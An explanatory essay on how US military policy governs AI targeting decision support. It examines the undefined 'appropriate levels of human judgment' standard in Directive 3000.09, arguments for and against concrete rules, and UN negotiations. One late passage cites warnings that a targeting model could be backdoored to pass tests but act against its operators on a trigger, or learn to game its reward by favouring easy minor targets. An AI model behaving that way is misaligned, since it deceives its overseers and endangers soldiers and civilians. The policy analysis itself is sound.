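# Open-ended human-judgment standards and concrete rules for military AI decision support

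## What the human-judgment standards say and which systems they cover

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and propose targets, while a person decides whether to attack. Their policies therefore have to describe what that person must do before deciding. Suppose software proposes a building as a target and an officer must approve or reject it. The army could require the officer to use "appropriate judgment", or it could require two named people to confirm the building from imagery no more than six hours old. An inspector can check the two-person requirement afterwards from a log containing only two names and a timestamp. To check for appropriate judgment, the inspector has to decide how much judgment the case called for, and another inspector may disagree.

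Legal theorists call the two-person requirement a rule because its drafters fix its content in advance, so the facts alone determine whether someone complied. Appropriate judgment is a standard, meaning that whoever applies it decides what it requires by judging the particular case.

Any general wording leaves some borderline cases uncertain, whether or not the drafters wanted it to. For example, it may be unclear whether a radar picture counts as imagery, or whether a second officer has "confirmed" a building after glancing at the first officer's screen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this kind of uncertainty open texture. The dispute over military AI, however, is mainly about deliberate openness, where a drafter who could have written "six hours" writes "recent" so that others can specify the requirement later.

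### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The most influential standard of this kind is in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The reissue, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed only one word of that sentence, "shall" to "will". Both versions have a glossary that defines even minor terms such as "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". No formal or agreed definition exists elsewhere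 either, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), and "meaningful human control", the phrase that many campaigners and some states prefer, is just as ambiguous.

The central sentence sets a design requirement. A weapon meets it if the design leaves room for judgment, whether or not the operator uses that room. A different paragraph requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when military personnel may use force. The military services must also certify that operators have had enough training in a system's capabilities and tactics to exercise such judgment.

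The testing duties are more definite. A weapon must go through realistic trials against adversaries who adapt to it. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input. Its interface must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The 2012 text said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons behave this way, but the drafters loosened this in 2023 to providing "sufficient confidence" that they do.

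Senior review comes closest to a rule. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that work under an operator's supervision, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Anyone with access to the file can check whether the right people signed. But the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment, a phrase that is undefined.

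The directive also has open texture in a definition that its drafters tried to make exact. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The 2023 glossary excludes a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one at a time.

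The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the central phrase as requiring that people take part in deciding "how, when, where, and why" forces use a weapon, but not that they control it by hand. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote an example from Kelley Sayler of the same service, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

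The Pentagon has at times described its policy as stricter than that. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's reading, because it defines weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how to get them approved.

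### AI decision support in one strike

AI decision support is software that analyses, recommends or ranks options for a person who makes the decision. It does not itself apply force. The best-known American example is Maven, which dates from 2017. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, says that Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps commands locate things and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. A later form, the Maven Smart System, is software for intelligence and targeting. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that the deputy secretary of defense made it a formal programme of record in March 2026.

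A hypothetical strike on a missile launcher near a town shows the stages at which AI decision-support software could be used. Real systems may cover only some of them.

| Stage | What the software proposes | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | A stretch of road for a drone to watch | An intelligence officer sends the drone |
| Detection | A box around a vehicle, with the label "launcher" and a confidence score | An analyst accepts or corrects the label |
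| Nomination | A ranked list of targets that combines imagery, intercepted signals and older reports | A targeting officer puts the launcher forward |
| Planning | An aircraft, a missile and a time, with an estimate of civilian harm | Planners accept or change the plan, and a military lawyer advises |
| Approval | A summary of the case for the strike | The commander approves, delays or refuses |

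A person decides at every stage, but after the first stage that person works from material the software has already shaped. If the software labels a lorry as a launcher and the analyst accepts the label, the commander sees a launcher and a plan to strike it. A vehicle that the software ranked near the bottom may never reach the commander at all. So it can be true that "the human makes the decision" throughout a strike without it being clear how much each person examined.

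General-purpose language models are also used in this chain. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, including in the war in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to be running any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon system. As far as is publicly known, then, the most capable models are used in advisory roles, where the directive gives the least guidance.

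### Where the directive stops

Suppose the aircraft in the example fires a missile that homes in on the launcher by itself. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 governs its testing, its interface and the training of its operators. The directive does not cover the headquarters software that labelled the vehicle, ranked it and drafted the plan. The 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The 2012 version also applied only to weapon systems, but did not state this exclusion explicitly.

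The 2023 reissue did not extend the directive to decision support, though some web pages say it did. The official text contains the exclusion, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among the directive's limits. An official who briefed reporters on the update called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to a 2023 Department of Defense article.

Coverage depends more on where the software sits than on what it does. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, cue them to an operator and prioritize selected targets. The directive covers these functions on an armed drone but not on a headquarters server, even though the person at the screen may see a similar box around a similar vehicle. The boundary is open to some argument because the directive relies on the department's general dictionary to define "weapon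 system", and a lawyer might treat software that serves a single launcher as part of the weapon.

Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that commands drones and munitions. They point out that the definition is based on what a system does, which is select and engage targets, yet people still apply it to the drone or the munition. But their proposed wording keeps the requirement that a system act without further human intervention. Software that can only make proposals, and must wait for a commander to approve them, would stay outside their definition too. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall under the current policy. The 2023 exclusion seems to leave such AI outside the policy if it is not part of a weapon system.

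If the directive covered decision support on the same terms as semi-autonomous weapons, decision support would be subject to the design requirement on human judgment, the trials against adaptive adversaries, the interface requirements and the certified training. It would not need senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says the department used many such tools to plan strikes in Iran, and that a House proposal would require some governance of them (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In June 2026 the president ordered the directive updated within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to read, though a replacement may exist.

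### What does reach decision support

The law of war applies to an attack whatever tools were used to plan it. A commander who relies on an AI recommendation must still direct the attack at a military objective and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The commander must also respect proportionality, which bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. These duties come from treaties and international custom, so a change in Pentagon policy cannot repeal them, and NSPM-11 requires military AI to operate in accordance with applicable law. But "excessive" and "feasible" are also open-ended standards, and the law does not specify how much time, how many sources or how many people are needed to check a software recommendation.

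Command responsibility also still applies. Under the law of war, commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This fits decision support awkwardly, because software is not a subordinate and commits no crimes. For an AI-proposed target, the ordinary accountability of the person who approves it matters more. The Pentagon official whom NOTUS quotes said that the person operating an AI tool and that person's superiors, not the software, are accountable for using it lawfully. That covers decision support, though it is a statement to the press and not a regulation.

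The NSPM-11 passage that Bondar and Mande cite as placing accountability at every level of command sets out obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not specify who is accountable for a badly chosen target.

The nearest thing to a human-judgment standard for decision support is in the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and they apply to all AI capabilities, not just weapons. Under the "responsible" principle, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The directive also uses the word "appropriate", and neither document defines it. The "reliable" principle is more specific. It requires each AI capability to have "explicit,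 well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. The 2023 directive deliberately leaves the details to the department's research and AI chiefs, telling them to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice.

The principles appear to still be in force, though this is harder to confirm. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January put speed first, and Defense One (2026) quotes a section of it on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In June, NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The principles are older than that memorandum and come from a separate order by a secretary of defense, so the rescission does not appear to affect them. The best evidence that they survive is GAO's report, which came out after both documents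 and describes Responsible AI, in the present tense, as the department's approach to implementing the principles.

Congress has also assumed that they, or something like them, will survive. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for 2026 requires a common framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and that the framework must cover "compliance with ethical principles". The mandatory assessments apply to systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a targeting tool used by a small specialist staff might not be covered.

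In the same GAO report, officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

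## Why governments keep the standard open

The United States has explained the word "appropriate" mainly to other governments, at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of its official case for keeping the standard open is therefore an argument against new international rules, and parts of it are weaker when applied to what an army should tell its own officers.

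In April 2016 the US delegate complained that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people and machines interact throughout a weapon's development and use, not only when deciding to engage a target. That supports using a broader phrase, but this one is just as subjective. According to Just Security, the US mission said in a separate statement that year that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

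The United States made the fullest version of the case in a working paper for the same talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare and situation, or even every function within one weapon. The United States repeated the passage almost word for word in the views it sent to the UN secretary-general in 2024.

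The 2018 paper also separates judgment from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment" by only pressing a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. An officer clicking through a list of targets from headquarters software would fit the same description.

Officials wrote in the same paper that the requirement deliberately permits weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". So one purpose of the open wording was to keep autonomous weapons available. That purpose does not apply to decision support, where a person makes the decision.

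### Missile defence and planned strikes

The United States argues that the policy should not fix a level of human judgment, because the right level depends on context. The Phalanx gun on US warships and the Aegis and Patriot missile systems can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. If a person had to approve each shot, some missiles would get through. A planned strike on a headquarters, however, may take days to prepare, which leaves time for analysts, a lawyer and a commander to examine it. Any single level of judgment would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

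The premises are sound, but they only rule out using one rule for every situation. An army could keep the two-person check on recent imagery for planned targets, require one person with a live picture to confirm a moving target, and require no confirmation for an incoming missile. An inspector could check compliance with each rule from a log.

US officials already sort cases in this way. In *Agenda item 5(d)*, a 2020 statement to the talks, they recalled that an earlier US paper had described three general scenarios for autonomous functions in weapons, and that they had proposed specific conclusions about how the law of war applies to them. The directive also sorts cases, exempting some supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* explains. If the drafters could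 describe missile defence exactly enough to exempt it, they could also have given it its own rule.

A defender of the open standard can answer that situations vary widely within any category. "Planned strike" covers an attack on a radar in an empty desert and an attack on one floor of an apartment block. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the law-of-war centre at West Point, gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy threat, which may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition (a drone that circles before it attacks) over a dense city. For this reason the United States relies on senior officials to assess each new weapon and the conditions in which forces will use it. On this view, these assessments give "appropriate" a definite meaning for each weapon.

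It does so only if the reviews take place. In 2019, seven years after the directive came out, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. When campaigners asked about the history of the process in early 2023, the department said it could not comment on specific weapons. The directive doesn't cover headquarters software, so it assigns no one to decide what "appropriate" requires of the people who use each tool.

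Written requirements can still allow for context. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) calls for the department to define appropriate human judgment clearly. He also opposes sweeping constraints and proposes a checklist that requires planners to set restrictions for each operation. He wrote it for autonomous weapons, but a targeting staff could use a similar checklist for software recommendations. An inspector could check whether the staff had completed it, but judging whether the restrictions were sensible would still take expertise.

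The United States and six allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom) have moved partway toward concrete rules. Their draft articles on autonomous weapons, which the United States summarised in 2024, require good faith and due diligence from anyone who relies on an autonomous function to identify, select or engage targets. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

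Suppose software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher, and an officer has to decide whether to trust it. The officer would ask how often the software mistakes lorries for launchers in that terrain, whether an analyst is free to check the label, and whether the launcher is about to fire. The test is still a standard, because the officer has to weigh the answers. But instructors can teach the three questions, and an investigator can ask afterwards what the officer knew about each.

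### Keeping up with the technology

U.S. officials argued in 2018 that best practices might soon change, and that a weapon that would be indiscriminate if built then might, with later technology, spare more civilians than its alternatives. A text that codified existing practice would then forbid weapons that had become safer. The United States therefore called it "impractical" to codify best practices or set new international standards, and urged governments instead to share their practices and review weapons under the general principles of the law of war.

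Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS in June 2026 that you create a policy and "six months later it's outdated". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, told the same outlet that the drafters wrote the current version to adapt to new technologies.

The directive's own history gives Horowitz some support. In the 2023 reissue, the drafters changed only one word of its central sentence but had to revise more specific passages. The 2012 exemption for missile defences did not cover a weapon at a different site from its human supervisor. That text went out of date as the Pentagon moved towards spreading its defences over networks, and in 2023 the drafters widened the exemption to cover weapons that are "not co-located".

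The survival of wording as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also weak evidence of its merit, because it commits nobody to anything that a new sensor or model could make obsolete.

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on its subject. A minimum confidence score for target labels might need rewriting with every new model. A requirement that two named people confirm a target could last through several generations of technology because it does not mention the technology. The United States relies on the same distinction when it defends its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition is based on what the weapon does, whatever kind of algorithm it uses, just as the law of war applies equally to solid-fuel and liquid-fuel rockets. That definition is much more exact than the word "appropriate", and its core has lasted since 2012.

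At the 2016 talks, a speaker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested a way to find requirements that would stay valid as technology improves. The speaker proposed imagining all the technology one could want, rather than starting from what machines can do now, and then asking which decisions would still require human judgment and why (CNAS, 2016).

For the rest, fast change is a reason to revise often, at least where revision is easy. Rounds himself added that "you just have to try to keep up". The Pentagon has revised slowly. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the new version. Washington has since ordered annual reviews.

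The argument from technical change is strongest where rules are hard to revise. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a forum where any one of them can block an agreement. If they did write a confidence score into a treaty, their forces might be bound by it for decades. But the 2018 paper was about international standards. A command within one army can put the details likely to go out of date in a manual or an operating procedure and change them when the software changes.

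Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harmful weapons, proposed a similar approach in *Evaluating human control* (2013), combining a general legal duty to ensure meaningful human control with more detailed guidance. The group argued that this would leave flexibility for future technology.

The United States resists an international obligation but does not object to writing practices down. Meier proposed a non-binding document on best practices for weapons reviews in 2016, and in 2022 the United States and five allies submitted a paper called "Principles and Good Practices". This position leaves open whether the United States should require its own commands to write down the details for decision support.

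### Room for the commander

The drafters of a rule cannot foresee every situation in a war. A mandatory human step takes time and attention, and in some situations the delay will kill people or lose the engagement. The commander on the spot knows more than the drafters did and is accountable for the result. Defenders of the open standard therefore conclude that the commander should decide how much human involvement is enough.

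US officials like to illustrate this with the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands it back. A rule that the pilot must confirm first would defeat the purpose. The Lieber Institute article adds that a rigid requirement of human control could keep a warship's operators in manual mode against fast-moving threats. It also reports that the US regularly argues at the talks that fixed standards would hamper forces whose adversaries accept no such limits.

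The same latitude can also endanger people. The widened exemption for missile defences allows a weapon to fire even when the network fails and its remote supervisor can neither see the situation nor give orders. Breaking Defense points out that this could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack. But it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

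These examples involve decisions made in seconds, but decision support often allows more time. A commander approving a list of buildings to strike tomorrow can wait for a second analyst, but may not be able to if the target is a mobile launcher preparing to fire. The argument therefore applies much more to some AI-assisted decisions than to others, and a rule could distinguish them by the time available.

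Another part of the US case fits decision support better. US officials wrote in 2018 that automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator more time to understand the broader situation. If software finds vehicles in drone footage, the analyst no longer has to search every frame and can find out who is standing near them. A rule requiring the analyst to search the footage again by hand would waste that time. But a headquarters can use the saved time to examine each target more closely or to approve more targets, and the "appropriate" standard does not specify which.

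CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies US military operations, raises a more fundamental objection, that a fixed human step may not protect anyone. People also misidentify targets, and CNA found that human judgment at the moment of pulling the trigger "is not perfect". Even if a rule requires a second person to check the screen, that person may still miss a mistake. CNA recommended focusing on reducing mistaken attacks and building a safety net from good targeting practice, policy and testing.

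This is a good reason not to rely on one last approval, but it is a weaker argument against rules for the earlier stages of a strike, such as how old the imagery may be or who must compare the software's label with another source. CNA's safety net needs requirements of some kind at those stages, where decision-support software is used most. An army also can't easily manage by outcomes alone, because it learns that it hit the wrong building only afterwards, if at all.

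Although the argument is about commanders, others use the flexibility before they do. The directive's central sentence is a design requirement, so a weapon's programme office and contractor are the first to decide what is appropriate. The makers of a targeting tool have similar discretion, without even that sentence to guide them. They choose what the screen shows, how many recommendations arrive in an hour and whether approval takes one click or several. A tool built for fast approval leaves a commander less room for judgment than the word "flexible" suggests.

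The central sentence also does not require anyone to record what level of judgment they chose, or why. The United States told the UN in 2024 that automatic logs could strengthen accountability by helping investigators examine how a weapon performed and how people used it. A log from a targeting tool might show that an officer approved a strike five seconds after the software proposed it. But investigators could not determine from the log whether five seconds was enough, because the standard does not specify how much time is enough. Deveraux suggests formal investigations and a database of mishaps, modelled on the one for aviation safety. These would cover cases that went wrong, but not the ordinary use of discretion.

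A default rule would allow for unexpected situations by letting a named person depart from it, provided that person records the reason. For example, the rule might require two people to confirm every AI-proposed target. The commander could skip the second confirmation when a launcher is about to fire, then record why once the danger has passed. The deputy secretary's power to waive senior review is already somewhat similar.

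Defenders of the open standard could reply that officers will see each recorded departure from the default as evidence against them, and will follow the default even when they should not. Departures may also become so common in a long campaign that officers record a stock phrase as the reason. These are real drawbacks, but whether they are worse than leaving each officer to work out the standard alone depends partly on how often the same kind of decision comes up.

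Even sympathetic observers see limits to the argument for flexibility. The Lieber Institute article says a flexible standard may work well in short, narrow engagements, where operators can stay focused. It expresses doubt that the standard would work in sustained, high-volume targeting, and calls for minimum review protocols to supplement it.

### Wording that governments can agree on

Governments also favor loose wording because it lets states agree on a text when they do not agree on the substance. They seldom give this reason in public, and it appears mostly in the negotiating record. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) noted broad agreement that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but less clarity beyond that.

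Nearly ten years later the experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase included both "judgment", which the Americans wanted, and "control", which the campaigners wanted. In a UN transcript, Finland's delegate called such wording a compromise Finland could accept and described "context-appropriate" as a "necessary caveat" to "human control". In another, Greece's delegate preferred an earlier wording of a similar passage but supported the new one.

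The United States and campaigners for meaningful human control can both cite, for example, the same sentence from the expert group's 2023 report. In it, the group, which decides by consensus, agreed that control over weapon systems is needed to uphold the law of war. The United States quoted the sentence approvingly in 2024 and added that software and autonomous functions can provide the control, whereas the campaigners want a person to provide it.

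The United States has also used broad wording to attract support for its own declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 states had endorsed by May 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration applies to the full range of military AI, including decision support. Its measures include "appropriate and rigorous testing" and "appropriate safeguards", so each government can decide what is appropriate.

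Reaching this kind of agreement can mean removing the more testable parts of a text. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. "Adequately" is vague too, but an engineer can at least measure how reliable a weapon is.

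Loose wording can still fail to win agreement. In March 2026 the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks.

The experts adopted a final report on 4 September. US and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt on the last day, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, raises the question in its subtitle of whether this was "consensus without agreement".

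Defenders of the practice can say that a vague text keeps the major military powers in the process and gives later negotiators something to fill in. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, accepted part of this argument in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), saying that the report did not reflect all the progress at the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

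The report left the main dispute to a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Delegates had to consider whether to start negotiating new rules and whether any agreement should be legally binding. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, and that observers expected the United States to oppose negotiating one.

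An army does not need the consent of Russia or Finland to write instructions for its own targeting staff, so the diplomatic reason has little bearing on decision support inside one force. It may matter more in a legislature. The Senate's draft of this year's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that the text does not detail what that judgment would look like. If the bill passes, the phrase will apply by law to attack planning, which the directive does not cover.

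## The case that vagueness blocks training, testing and accountability

In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Writing the phrase into law would address only the second objection, because the phrase would still be undefined.

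Critics have objected to the missing definition since the directive came out in November 2012. That week, the political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the directive seemed to aim for "more ambiguity and flexibility than structure". After the 2023 reissue, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic complained that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who will determine it.

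An army could manage with either a definition precise enough for anyone to apply or a named person who decides each case, as a judge decides what is "reasonable". US policy provides neither for the headquarters software that proposes targets.

The Pentagon has previously removed a word because it was unclear. Human Rights Watch found that the drafters deleted several references to "control" in 2023, and an official explained that people had asked what the word meant and how it differed from "judgment". People have been asking what "appropriate" means for longer than they asked about "control".

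### What an instructor can grade

In a hypothetical exercise, an officer reviews 40 targets that software has proposed, including two errors that the instructors planted. The officer approves one target after 20 seconds on the summary screen, without opening the imagery. One instructor passes this decision because the software has a good record and the officer had other targets waiting. Another fails it because a careful officer would have looked at the imagery. Neither can show from the word "appropriate" that the other is wrong, so what trainees learn depends on who teaches them. If a rule required the officer to open the imagery and note its age, both instructors would give the same mark.

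Grading by results does not solve the problem. If two of 40 targets are planted errors, an officer who approves all 40 without looking is right 38 times, or 95%. An officer who catches both errors but wrongly rejects three good targets scores lower, with 37 right. To reward the second officer, the instructor must decide how many good targets it is worth rejecting to catch one bad one, and that decision already partly defines appropriate judgment.

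Much of what critics want officers to learn doesn't depend on a definition of "appropriate". In April 2025, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* called for every user of decision support to learn how the system produces its output and where it is weak, including how an enemy might deceive it. Users should also learn to recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An instructor can test officers on all of this without defining the term, so the objection about vagueness applies to the decision itself rather than to this training.

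Defenders of the open standard can reply that other professions routinely train people to apply standards. Law students learn what "reasonable care" requires by reading decided cases, and junior doctors learn by presenting patients to senior ones. No statute sets how many minutes a radiologist must spend on a scan. A targeting school could collect cases of past strikes, tell students what the officer in each case knew at the time, and have them argue about what the officer should have done.

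This is a good reply, but it depends on having decided cases to learn from. Courts publish their reasons, and later courts follow them. A junior doctor is corrected within hours and often sees whether the patient recovers, while a targeting officer may never find out who was in the building. The Pentagon has declined to discuss its reviews of individual weapons, so instructors can't teach from those decisions either.

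The ICRC recommends reviewing, after each use, how users responded to the software's output. An army that did this and circulated the results to its targeting schools would gradually build a casebook. Until then, instructors rely mainly on their own experience, and few of them have used the software for long.

### What an evaluator can pass or fail

An evaluator can measure how long officers spend on each recommendation and what share of false labels they catch. If the officers catch 70%, the evaluator cannot say whether the tool passes. The contractor may argue that 70% is appropriate when launchers move quickly, and nothing in the requirement contradicts that.

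The rival phrase has the same weakness. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) observed that designers and engineers lack clear requirements for building systems that stay under such control. They proposed several properties, including that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An evaluator could use this property to fault a tool that makes an officer answerable for a label but hides the image it was based on, though the property doesn't set a threshold for passing.

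Critics can challenge a defined term more precisely than an undefined one. The directive requires tests to show that weapons avoid "unintended engagements". It defined these in 2012 as force that damaged people or objects the operators had not intended to target, and in 2023 as force used "against" them. Human Rights Watch reads the new wording as leaving out a strike that hits its intended target but also wrecks infrastructure that civilians need. A Pentagon official said the purpose was to broaden the definition. Whoever is right, the two sides can compare the texts and work out which failures a test would now miss, which they cannot do for "appropriate" because the directive does not define it.

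Defenders can answer that pass marks don't belong in a general policy because each programme office sets them for its own system. Armed forces normally buy equipment this way, and the answer is fair as long as somebody is required to set the mark and write it down. Several of the ICRC's recommendations on decision support work similarly. They call for developers to retest a tool whenever its intended use changes, record the limits of the testing, and tell users if the tool was tested only in simulation. An auditor can check whether developers did all this without deciding how reliable the tool must be.

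Even with an exact pass mark, passing a test would be weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it seems. The ICRC points out that training data can lose their value soon after a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. A tool that passed may therefore fail months later. Errors can also build up when several tools contribute to one decision. If three tools are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

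Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, add that an adversary could sabotage a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears. They also warn that developers may accidentally reward a model for the wrong thing, so that it learns to favour minor targets that are easy to confirm. Such a model might score very well. These risks are a reason to test repeatedly and in different ways, but they do not support having no pass mark.

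### Crootof's minimum content

The law professor Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, explained that defining the phrase may not resolve its vagueness because states could disagree about what it requires. One state might require a person to approve each action, another might require only that a person be able to veto actions, and a third might consider the original programming enough.

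Crootof then compared several attempts at a definition. The Center for a New American Security, for example, asked for informed and conscious decisions, sufficient information to ensure that the action is lawful, and proper training. She predicted that states would move on to arguing about what "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" mean.

She objected more strongly to the definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scholars. It requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of calling off the attack quickly. No army has ever fought like that. As the Center for a New American Security noted, people have attacked without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. Crootof worried that such a requirement could lead to more deaths, because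 a commander might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile, which needs less force and endangers fewer civilians.

Crootof nevertheless defends vague wording, because states can agree on it early and adapt it as weapons change. She limits the vagueness with what she calls an interpretive floor, made up of the existing law-of-war duties on distinction, proportionality and precautions. She would reject any definition that puts human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

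This floor adds little for instructors and evaluators, because those duties are open-ended too. It is more useful for judging proposed rules. For example, a rule requiring a second person's check would fail Crootof's test if it made no exception for a launcher about to fire at a town.

### Speed

Saxon (2016) predicts in *A human touch* that the human-judgment standard will eventually become "ineffective and irrelevant" as autonomous technology gets faster and armies feel pressure to exploit it. Saxon wrote about weapons, and noted that a new American anti-ship missile could fly hundreds of miles and then identify and destroy a ship without human oversight, even though the United States called it semi-autonomous.

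The argument also applies to decision support, especially under an open standard, because what is appropriate depends partly on how much time the situation allows. If an enemy starts approving strikes in two minutes, an officer who used to take twenty can sensibly conclude that two is now appropriate, without anyone having broken the standard or announced a change to it. A ten-minute minimum would come under the same pressure, but somebody would have to rewrite or waive it, which would leave a record.

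The conditions Saxon described are now visible. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" about shooting. Cooper added that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. An officer may therefore keep the final decision but have far less time to make it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

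Armies can choose to go slower, at least against targets that are not time-sensitive. The ICRC suggests that they consider preserving "tactical patience" by slowing down at certain points in planning. The open standard permits this, but it also lets commanders speed up, and they have a strong reason to do so when a rival is moving faster.

### Who answers for a bad strike

To hold an officer responsible for a bad strike, an investigator has to show that the officer had a duty and breached it. If the duty was to use appropriate judgment, the officer can say that a quick look seemed appropriate at the time, and the investigator must persuade others that it was not. If the duty was to consult a second source, the investigator can start by finding out whether the officer did.

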